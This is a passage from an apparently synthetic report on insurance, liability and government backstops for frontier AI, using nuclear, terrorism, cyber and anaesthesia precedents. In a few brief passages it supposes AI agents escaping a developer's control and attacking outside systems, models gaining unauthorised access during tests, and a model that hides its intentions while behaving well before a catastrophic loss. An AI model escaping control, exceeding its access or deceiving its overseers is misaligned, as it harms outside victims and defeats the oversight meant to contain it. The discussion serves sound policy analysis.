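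Nuclear treaties elsewhere commit governments more explicitly to sharing the cost. The Paris Convention, which covers mainly western European countries, requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

### How governments insure terrorism

Congress created a different kind of backstop after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers began to exclude terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses. Under terms Congress set in 2019, each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government pays 80% of the rest if total losses exceed $200 million, but it does not share total losses beyond $100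 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1.2 billion of losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million.

The government charges nothing upfront for this protection, but it can later recover some of its costs through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

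Britain's Pool Re began in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army drove reinsurers out of the market. British insurers jointly own the pool and pass terrorism risk to it along with part of their premiums. The pool pays claims from the fund it has built up. If the fund runs out, the Treasury has promised to lend the pool money, which it must repay. The Treasury charges for this promise, so taxpayers receive some income even in years when the pool doesn't need a loan.

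According to CSIS, both programmes have expanded to cover some cyberattacks, so governments can adapt a backstop to a digital risk. But a frontier developer's decisions affect how likely its model is to cause a disaster, whereas property owners do not cause the terrorist attacks that destroy their buildings. Free government cover for developers could therefore harm safety more than free terrorism cover does.

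### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI. Both industries have a few large companies, a small chance of an enormous loss and too little claims history to price that risk. Paying only after an accident also suits AI developers, because it does not tie up billions of dollars beforehand. Five developers could match the $15.0 billion that reactor owners have promised by pledging $3 billion each, but they would have to pledge $200 billion each to cover $1 trillion.

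Channelling all liability to one company is harder with AI than with nuclear power. A reactor stays where its owner built it, and only the owner operates it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot switch off the copies or see what people do with them. A thief can also copy a private model. Even a model that stays on the developer's computers has thousands of business users. If the developer had to pay for everything, a hospital would have less reason to test an AI agent before letting it control drug pumps. But the hospital might be unable to compensate victims if it remained liable. A law could channel only the largest losses to developers and leave ordinary errors with the businesses that use the models.

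The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every US commercial reactor and can make insurance a condition of the licence. No single agency does this for frontier models, although the Commerce Department has used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two of them temporarily. A foreign developer could also cause harm in the United States without belonging to an American scheme. A treaty could extend the scheme to foreign developers, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over that definition and over how much cover to require for accidents of different severity. Investigators can measure a radiation leak, but they may be unable to tell how much a chatbot contributed to a biological attack that also required stolen equipment and a trained microbiologist.

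### Layers for AI and a backstop held in reserve

Trout and colleagues think private markets could, with difficulty, cover an AI disaster costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They propose that commercial insurance pay first, then an industry mutual and catastrophe bonds, and finally the government. CSIS describes their scheme as having about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, though Trout and colleagues say the proportions in their diagram are illustrative.

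The next table applies layers of about that size to two hypothetical disasters. It assumes a $20 billion pool, $5 billion in bonds, and a developer that has $150 billion and is liable for all the losses.

| Who pays | $30 billion disaster | $1 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Bond investors | $5 billion | $5 billion |
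| The developer | $4.5 billion | $150 billion |
| The government or the victims | $0 | $824.5 billion |

The layers work well for the smaller disaster. After the larger one, private money covers less than a fifth of the loss and the developer has nothing left. Only a government could raise the rest quickly, by borrowing or raising taxes. Trout and colleagues argue that it would face pressure to do so anyway, so it should agree terms in advance. In return for promising to cover these losses, a government could require developers to pay premiums, improve their security and be more open. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

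CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop of this kind but wait to introduce it until there is enough data on losses to set its terms. It should cover only losses beyond what the industry itself pays, so that developers and insurers still lose money if they are careless. The law would have to define in advance which failures qualify, how large the total loss must be and which official decides. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A vague definition of an AI catastrophe could delay payments to far more people.

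A government backstop can affect behaviour even if it never pays out. Abraham and Sharkey expect concerns about insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS answers that the backstop would then cost nothing, which leaves out any effect on behaviour. In the judgment-proof example, a free government guarantee would compensate victims for the $850 billion the developer could not pay, but the precaution would still be worth only $75 million to the developer. Investors and customers might also worry less about the danger and put less pressure on the developer to reduce it.

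A government could correct this by charging for the guarantee according to risk. The expected cost of covering the $850 billion is $850 million a year. If the developer paid that as a fee and the precaution cut the fee by half, the precaution would save it $500 million in total, the same amount it saves society. The government would need a good estimate of the risk, though. Nuclear regulators did not manage to tie the fees for their guarantees to safety. They multiplied a plant's power output by a fixed number, so a safer plant paid as much as a riskier one of the same size.

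In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes a compulsory government guarantee with a fee for each large training run. The risk estimate would come from a yearly survey of independent experts, insurers and developers. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks each person for an answer and a prediction of what others will say, then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If 30% of experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the group had predicted that only 15% would, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, answering honestly is each person's best strategy if most others are honest. To stop developers from lowering their own fees, the government could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

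Fees could then help pay for safety research. Trout suggests a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. A project's funding would be the sum of the square roots of the contributions, squared. A project would get $4 million if one developer gave $4 million, but $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, with the government adding the other $12 million.

The survey can reward experts for answering honestly, but their honest estimates may still be wrong. If their estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 1%, the developer's fee would rise from $850 million to $8.5 billion, and no record of past disasters could show which estimate was correct. Trout says both mechanisms need more testing. Still, a rough fee would give developers more reason to take precautions than a free guarantee would, provided that the fee fell when they took them.

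### Human extinction

If AI killed everyone, no insurer or government would be left to pay compensation, and no victims would be left to receive it. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against this risk too. They could still charge developers for the risk in advance, as they tax pollution, but the size of the charge would be hard to defend. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that rate, preventing the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be worth about $4.4 quadrillion. A developer that created a 0.01% yearly chance of killing them all would owe about $440 billion a year, more than six times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A government that believed the estimate and charged that amount would in effect be banning the activity, and it might do better to ban it explicitly.

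Trout and his colleagues make a more modest case for insurance in the 2026 report. They argue that some smaller losses have the same causes as extinction would. Suppose a policy covers up to $2 billion of damage by AI agents that escape a developer's control. The insurer has reason to ask how the developer contains its models during tests, who can shut them down and how quickly anyone would notice an escape. Improving these safeguards would also reduce the chance of a much worse escape. A policy covering copyright claims would not have this effect, so which losses are insured matters more than the total amount of cover.

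The argument is weakest for a model that hides its intentions. Such a model might behave well for years and cause no small losses before an enormous one, so an insurer relying on past claims would charge the developer a low premium. Trout would have the mandate require insurers to search for new threats instead of waiting for claims, but insurers would have to find signs of deception that the developer's own tests had missed.

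## Judging whether insurance makes AI safer and more widely used

A policy that pays for 0.2% of a catastrophe's cost is worth requiring mainly if the insurer makes the developer safer. CSIS separately claims that American businesses will adopt AI more slowly if they cannot insure it. Insurance could have either effect without the other. Even with both effects, total errors could rise. If insurance led businesses to use AI for 50% more cases and cut errors per case by 20%, total errors would increase by 20%.

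### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can increase harm through moral hazard. Suppose Larkfield, the invented furniture shop, buys full cover for its agent's errors and stops paying a clerk to check large refunds. Errors rise from 100 to 130 a year. If the insurer instead makes Larkfield keep the clerk and check the agent's weight limits against the catalogue, errors might fall to 70. Trout accepts that both effects happen and tries to work out when to expect each.

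Insurers can make a company safer only if it was taking too little care before. A seller whose product hurts its own customers loses sales, so Trout expects insurers to add little there, or where losses are small and frequent. He sees the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and attacking other companies' computers. Those victims aren't customers who can stop buying from the developer, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident about rare disasters.

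Whether insurers use that room depends, in Trout's account, on several further conditions:

- **Clear and strict liability.** An insurer that can win by disputing fault may spend its money on lawyers instead of safety. Courts also judge negligence partly by industry practice, so a dominant insurer may prefer to keep the usual standard low.
- **A few large policies.** Inspecting a small shop costs too much compared with its premium. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.
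- **A specialist insurer, ideally a mutual.** Specialists know the technology, and the owners of a mutual gain directly when losses fall.
- **Limited competition between insurers.** An insurer that pays to make a customer safer loses the benefit if a competitor then offers that customer a lower price.
- **A stable risk with prompt claims.** Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour.
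- **Exposure to the catastrophe itself.** Insurers that cannot exclude a disaster have to study it beforehand, because waiting for claims could ruin them.

### The case that AI insurance will fail

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) predicts that insurers will do little for AI safety because they did little for cybersecurity. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts for them, as fire insurers had done for sprinklers. The market grew, but discounts for proven precautions never became widespread.

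Cyber insurers lacked good data because companies left many attacks undisclosed and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led them to raise premiums sharply. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but not that the company had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Proper testing would have cost more than insurers competing for new business wanted to spend.

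Most cyber insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Under that pricing, Larkfield would pay the same premium even if it halved its errors and prevented $250,000 of losses a year. The insurer could still make a profit, so it would have little reason to change its method. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance, but not the broader safety risks that people hope liability insurance will reduce.

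Insurers can even make customers less safe. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This makes the policyholder harder to sue, but it also leaves the company more vulnerable to another attack.

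Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved: they now scan customers' systems continuously, partly with data from cloud companies, and they agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. He also argues that even crude premiums do some good, because they rise as a company expands and so discourage excessive risk. That effect looks weak for a frontier developer. Even $200 million a year for a catastrophe policy would be only about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate, which would hardly slow a race for customers.

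Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which shows that insurers collect enough to pay claims but not that their customers suffer fewer attacks. CSIS gives cyber insurers more credit than Schwarcz and Wolff do, saying that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. But it also says that the market matured without insurers ever developing the means to verify what customers told them. Insurers may well have spread some useful precautions without knowing how well any particular customer had carried them out.

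### What insurers achieved elsewhere

Supporters of AI insurance cite more encouraging precedents. Most of the figures in the table come from Trout and colleagues and from Trout's reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. The last column takes other possible causes into account.

| Field | What insurers did | Change in harm | Credit due to insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Sent questionnaires, later scanned systems and required some controls | Ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020 | No clear improvement to credit |
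| Nuclear power | Inspected plants and charged less for safer ones | Serious US incidents fell more than tenfold | Probably some, shared with regulators and operators |
| Anaesthesia | Shared claims files and cut premiums by 15% to 25% for safer practice | Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s | Probably a good deal, alongside better equipment |
| Boilers and factories | Sent inspectors and safety engineers | Workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 | Some, shared with new liability laws |
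| Cars | Rated vehicles in crash tests and lobbied for airbags | Deaths per mile fell 90% over the 20th century | A small part of the total, more for recent car design |

Anaesthesia is the most useful of these precedents for AI, because insurers supplied information that nobody else had. Malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project. The society collected confidential files on finished claims from many insurers, looked for repeated causes of injury and promoted safer methods. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s.

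That share could also have fallen because patients made more claims over minor injuries, so the tenfold fall in deaths is better evidence. But the project started too late to explain the whole fall, and hospitals were adopting blood-oxygen monitors at about the same time. The claims files helped doctors argue for these monitors, so the two causes are hard to separate.

In nuclear power, insurers inspected plants, but they were only one of several groups that gave plant operators reasons to improve safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators set up an institute to accredit training and inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period. Operators also had their own reason to prevent accidents, because one that wrecked a reactor would lose a very expensive asset.

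Nuclear insurers estimated the risk of a serious incident better than the government did. In the 1970s they expected about one in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure proved roughly right. This is encouraging for those who want insurers to price the risk of a rare AI disaster, though estimating a risk well does not by itself reduce it. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

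The factory record is harder to interpret. From the 1910s, state laws made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent engineers to reduce claims. The laws alone would have given employers a financial reason to fit guards to their machines, even without an insurer's advice. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting the boilers it insured in 1866, but states later imposed boiler codes and makers used better steel, so its inspections can't explain all of the decline in explosions.

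The 90% figure for cars is nearly useless as evidence about insurers. They founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, after most of the fall had happened, and better roads, seat belts and drink-driving laws explain much of the rest. Rollovers provide more convincing evidence. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of that drop to design changes that followed the institute's ratings.

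Studies that compare similar people or companies under different insurance arrangements come closer to isolating the insurer's effect. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. He also cites contrary evidence, including a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong signs of moral hazard from car insurance.

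The evidence closest to the argument about premiums comes from underground fuel tanks. In a 2011 study that Trout also cites, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White examined what happened when a state stopped guaranteeing the cost of cleaning up leaks and owners had to turn to private insurers. Costly leaks fell by more than 20%. They compared private insurance with a government scheme that charged careful and careless owners the same, so the result supports pricing by risk but does not show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

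### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Frontier developers probably take too little care by Trout's standard, because they are racing for customers and their competitors also benefit from any safety research they publish. They can correct this themselves to some extent, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November 2026 without an insurer demanding it. There are also few enough leading developers for an insurer to inspect each one closely.

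Most of the other conditions are missing. Liability for AI is unsettled and mostly depends on fault, the technology changes within months, and insurers generally exclude the disasters they would most need to study. Developers have no mutual insurer, and the largest can insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout thinks captives would do almost nothing to restrain their owners. He concludes that insurers will not make frontier developers much safer unless governments intervene, so he wants governments to mandate catastrophe cover.

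Trout is therefore closer to Schwarcz and Wolff than the titles of their articles suggest. All three expect an ordinary insurance market to do little about catastrophic AI risk. Trout would create a special insurer to address it, while Schwarcz and Wolff would have regulators directly require incident reports, audits and tests. The two remedies overlap. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a new California law that makes large developers report their risks and safeguards. Trout welcomes the same law because it makes it harder for insurers and their customers to hide bad news.

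Existing AI insurance mostly covers deployers such as Larkfield for errors that hurt their own customers. Trout's theory gives insurers the smallest role here, because a shop with an unreliable agent loses customers anyway. He accepts that insurers can help a good seller prove its quality with a warranty or certificate, and can pay for research that no single company would fund.

Insurers can learn what works faster with AI than with any of the precedents. Trout and colleagues estimate that developers of AI agents complete a cycle of building, releasing and learning in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. Insurers can also cheaply attack a live agent to see how it fails, which would be too dangerous with a reactor. An insurer that noticed a weak safeguard in spring claims could require a better one by summer and see the result within a year.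 But it would have to keep repeating this process, because what it learned might not apply to the next model.

### How to test the safety claim

An insurer could test much of this by experiment. Suppose 1,500 businesses, each with about 100 agent errors a year, apply for cover. The insurer randomly assigns 500 to a policy priced by revenue, 500 to one with discounts for safeguards, and 500 to wait a year. If the discounts cut errors by 10%, the second group would have about 45,000 errors instead of 50,000. That difference would be far too large to be chance if businesses' error rates are otherwise similar. If the two insured groups had the same number of errors, Schwarcz and Wolff would be right about that market. If the businesses still waiting for cover had the fewest, moral hazard would have outweighed the insurer's efforts to reduce errors.

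The insurer would have to count the errors shown in the agents' records, rather than claims, because good lawyers can reduce claims without preventing any harm. It would also need to measure how serious the errors were, in case the safeguards stopped only trivial ones.

Catastrophes are too rare for such an experiment to show whether insurance prevents them. Researchers could instead compare near misses, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, before and after an insurer began inspecting developers. But there are only a handful of developers, and they all change their models constantly, so the answer would remain uncertain for years.

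### What surveys reveal about demand

The claim that a lack of insurance slows AI adoption rests mainly on surveys. Most of the 600 insurance buyers in the Geneva Association's survey said they would pay extra for cover tailored to generative AI, and over 90% expressed a need for it. Trout and colleagues describe these respondents as business leaders, but people whose job is buying insurance may be unusually likely to see a need for more of it. Their answers also didn't commit them to buying anything. These two results show interest in a product, but they don't show that anyone had cancelled an AI project for lack of it.

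Trout and colleagues also report that some 60% of business leaders have slowed AI projects over fears of errors. The figure comes from the consulting firm BCG's survey of 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) reports that 60% of the chief executives, rather than of all respondents, said they had "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions".

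That wording does not mention insurance. A chief executive who fears an agent will insult customers might decide not to deploy it even with generous insurance, because a payout would not restore the company's reputation. The article also appeared in January 2026, the month the standard exclusions for generative AI came into use, so the answers can hardly reflect their effect.

In the same survey, nearly all the chief executives expected AI agents to bring measurable returns in 2026. BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026) shows that companies planned to raise their AI spending from 0.8% to 1.7% of revenue. Many of the executives who had slowed some projects evidently still planned to spend much more on AI.

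Businesses were also cautious about AI long before insurers began to exclude it. ASIS International's *Companies Adopting Artificial Intelligence Are Concerned About the Risks* reports a 2020 survey in which more than half of executives said emerging risks had slowed adoption. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so they can't show a trend, but the earlier one shows that businesses can be cautious about AI even without insurance exclusions.

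Business leaders surveyed by the insurance broker Gallagher were most concerned about errors once AI was in use, followed by privacy violations (33%) and legal liability (31%), according to Risk & Insurance's *Business AI Adoption Shifts Toward Risk-Aware Approach*. Liability insurance addresses the last of these most directly. Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the insurer AIUC, says legal liability has held back wider use of AI at larger companies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* quotes him but adds that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

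### The $200 billion estimate

AIUC has also put a price on the problem. It estimates that about $200 billion of US output depends on insurers doing their part. Trout and colleagues set out the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Without AI, US output grows by 2% a year, from $30 trillion to $36.57 trillion in ten years.
2. AI raises that by 5.4%, a figure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which adds $1.97 trillion.
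3. The IMF scores the United States at 0.77 out of 1 for its readiness for AI. AIUC assumes that the score would be 0.71 if insurers did badly and 0.79 if they did well.
4. AI's contribution changes in proportion to the score, so it falls by $154 billion in the bad case and rises by $51 billion in the good one. The gap between them is about $205 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is the difference in a single year's output ten years from now, about 0.5% of the total, not a sum over the decade. Compared with the IMF's own forecast, bad insurance would cost $154 billion. The 5.4% boost is the top of the IMF's range, and half that boost would halve the result.

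The estimate depends almost entirely on the third step, for which AIUC offers no data on insurance. AIUC assumes that insurers affect only the part of the score that covers regulation and ethics, which makes up a quarter of the total. To raise the whole score by 0.08, insurers would therefore have to raise that part by 32% of its full range, which is a very large effect to expect from one industry. If the whole score rose by 0.02 instead, the calculation would give about $51 billion.

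AIUC sells AI insurance, so it gains if people believe the larger figure. To its credit, it publishes its assumptions, so anyone can substitute their own. The calculation assumes that insurance matters a great deal to adoption, so the estimate is best read as an illustration of how much money would be involved if that were true.

### Growth while exclusions spread

Business use of AI has grown quickly. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on frontier AI rose by more than 300% in 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, more than six months after the new standard exclusions became available to insurers. CSIS's worst case, in which a lack of insurance brings the AI revolution to "a screeching halt", has not happened so far.

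This growth is weaker evidence against the milder claim. Spending might have risen faster with better insurance, and most businesses had not yet lost their cover. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent cover in older policies, according to Trout and colleagues. Exclusions can't discourage businesses whose policies don't contain them, and may not discourage those that have never read their policies.

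Lack of insurance has most clearly stopped activity where another party required proof of cover. Ports turned away uninsured tankers, and after the 2001 attacks banks would not lend for buildings without terrorism cover. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot show they are insured. Nobody is likely to ask Larkfield for proof that its chatbot is covered, so an exclusion might not change its plans, though Larkfield would lose more money when something went wrong.

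A hospital may demand proof of insurance from a 20-person company selling it a diagnostic agent, and the company is too small to promise that it could pay a large claim itself. A global bank building the same kind of tool for its own use could bear the loss. Insurance would therefore probably affect adoption first among small suppliers to cautious customers in high-stakes fields. This fits the demand for insurance that Trout and colleagues describe, which is concentrated among technology suppliers, investor-backed companies, and finance, law and medicine.

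### How to test the adoption claim

Because policies renew throughout the year, researchers could compare businesses whose insurer added an AI exclusion in January with similar businesses whose policies did not change until December. Suppose 40% of each group used AI agents at the start. By November, 46% of 1,000 businesses with the exclusion use them, compared with 52% of 1,000 without it. The exclusion would appear to have reduced adoption by six percentage points, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

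Insurers might add exclusions first for the customers whose AI use worries them most, which would distort a comparison between businesses with and without exclusions. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing businesses in states that had approved an insurer's exclusion with the same insurer's customers in states that had not. They should also ask whether each business knew about its exclusion, whether a customer or lender had demanded proof of cover, and which AI uses the business had dropped or postponed. For example, a shop might keep its chatbot but abandon a plan to let it order stock, which would not show up in a simple count of AI users.

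The claim that insurance exclusions slow AI adoption would be false for the kinds of business studied if those that knew about their exclusions kept adopting AI as fast as the others, including for high-stakes work. If only businesses that had to show proof of cover slowed down, affordable policies for small suppliers would increase adoption more than a general campaign against exclusions.
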